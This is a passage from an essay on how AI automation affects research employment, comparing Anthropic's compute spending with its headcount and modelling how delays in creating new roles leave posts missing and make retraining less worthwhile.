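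Compute spending has grown much faster than staff. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

| Anthropic | 2023 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 300 (late in the year) | about 5,000 (June) | 17-fold |
| Compute and infrastructure, per year | $0.43 billion | about $40 billion (third-quarter rate) | 92-fold |
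| Compute and infrastructure per employee | $1.4 million | about $8 million | 5.5-fold |

The table shows that a company can hire rapidly while staff become a smaller share of its spending. Restrepo predicts a shift in the same direction for the whole economy. The table doesn't measure how far AI has replaced researchers, because much of the computing serves customers.

Mentat also points out that Google had about 32,000 employees when its revenue passed $30 billion, more than six times as many as Anthropic had at a similar revenue. AI may explain some of the difference, but Anthropic also rents much of its computing from other companies, whose staff don't appear in its headcount. Headcounts include salespeople and lawyers too, so they don't show how many of the new posts are in research.

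These companies are a poor guide to other research mainly because their income is growing so quickly. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls that disappointing by the company's standards. At that rate revenue would more than quadruple in a year. If a company's work quadruples and AI halves the hours each task takes, the company needs twice as many people. A university department with the same tools and a budget that rises by 3 percent needs about half as many people to do the same research, and can afford to keep the rest only if the tools cost little.

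Competition also pushes AI companies to hire, because a rival's better model can take their customers within weeks. An extra researcher who speeds up the next release is therefore very valuable to them, whereas an astronomy department has no comparable reason to hurry.

AI companies can hire researchers now without expecting to need them indefinitely. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October 2026 filing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI systems do the work of improving AI systems. For now, the company is hiring people to bring this about. Mowshowitz says it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. If it succeeds, machines would also do the new tasks that AI research creates.

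Epoch AI may be a slightly better comparison, since it does research without selling a fast-growing product. Its automation test had AI do graphic design and research tasks. In October, the newsletter that announced the results also advertised openings in both fields, as well as in product and media.

A list of tasks inside AI companies would be more informative than headcounts. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a first attempt, which divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates from 0 to 5 how far current AI automates each one. Repeating the ratings and adding new tasks as they appear would show whether AI takes longer to learn the new tasks than it took to learn the old ones. So far there has been only one round of ratings, based on the authors' own judgment.

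### When new roles come slowly

Even if people do get the new tasks, many researchers will lose out if those tasks arrive years after the old ones disappear. Suppose a field has 1,000 posts, AI eliminates 100 of them each year, and each lost post leads to a new one three years later. After three years the field has 700 posts, and it stays at that size as long as the process continues, because 100 posts are then created each year to replace the 100 lost.

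posts missing = posts lost per year × years of delay

If AI improves twice as fast and the delay stays the same, 600 posts are missing instead of 300. Once automation stops, all the posts come back within three years. By then, someone whose postdoc ended in the second year might have left science, though an economist who compared only the beginning and the end would find no loss.

Restrepo describes two ways the change could happen. If compute is scarce, employers automate a task only once they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. Wages for people with the relevant skill fall gradually as they move to other tasks, while total wages keep rising. If compute is plentiful but the technique is missing, employers automate a task as soon as somebody works out how, and employment in that task drops at once. People whose tasks can't yet be automated earn a large premium, which disappears when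 a machine can do the last task that only they could do.

Research in 2026 has some of both. Academic labs are short of compute, and Mol notes that the public cannot access swarms of a thousand agents, which slows automation even where the technique exists. A single release can also transform a field suddenly, as AlphaFold did, though structural biologists kept their jobs because it covered only one stage of their work. Laboratory technicians may be enjoying the premium that Restrepo describes, in job security if not in pay, while robots remain clumsy and expensive.

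Restrepo thinks a central question for governments is how to share these risks among workers. In research, funders could help share them by paying for bridging posts or letting people on existing grants retrain. Both would use money that could otherwise pay for new projects.

How quickly AI learns the new tasks also affects whether it's worth training for a new role. If a biologist needs a year to become good at evaluating AI models and the role lasts ten years, she spends a tenth of the role learning. If AI can do the work after two years, she spends half of it learning. An employer might not pay for that, and she might reasonably refuse. Telephone operators lost a job that had existed for decades, and the job of human computer lasted about a working lifetime. A role that lasts two years is shorter than a doctorate, so no university could design a degree for it. Labs would have to hire people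 for how quickly they can learn the next task.
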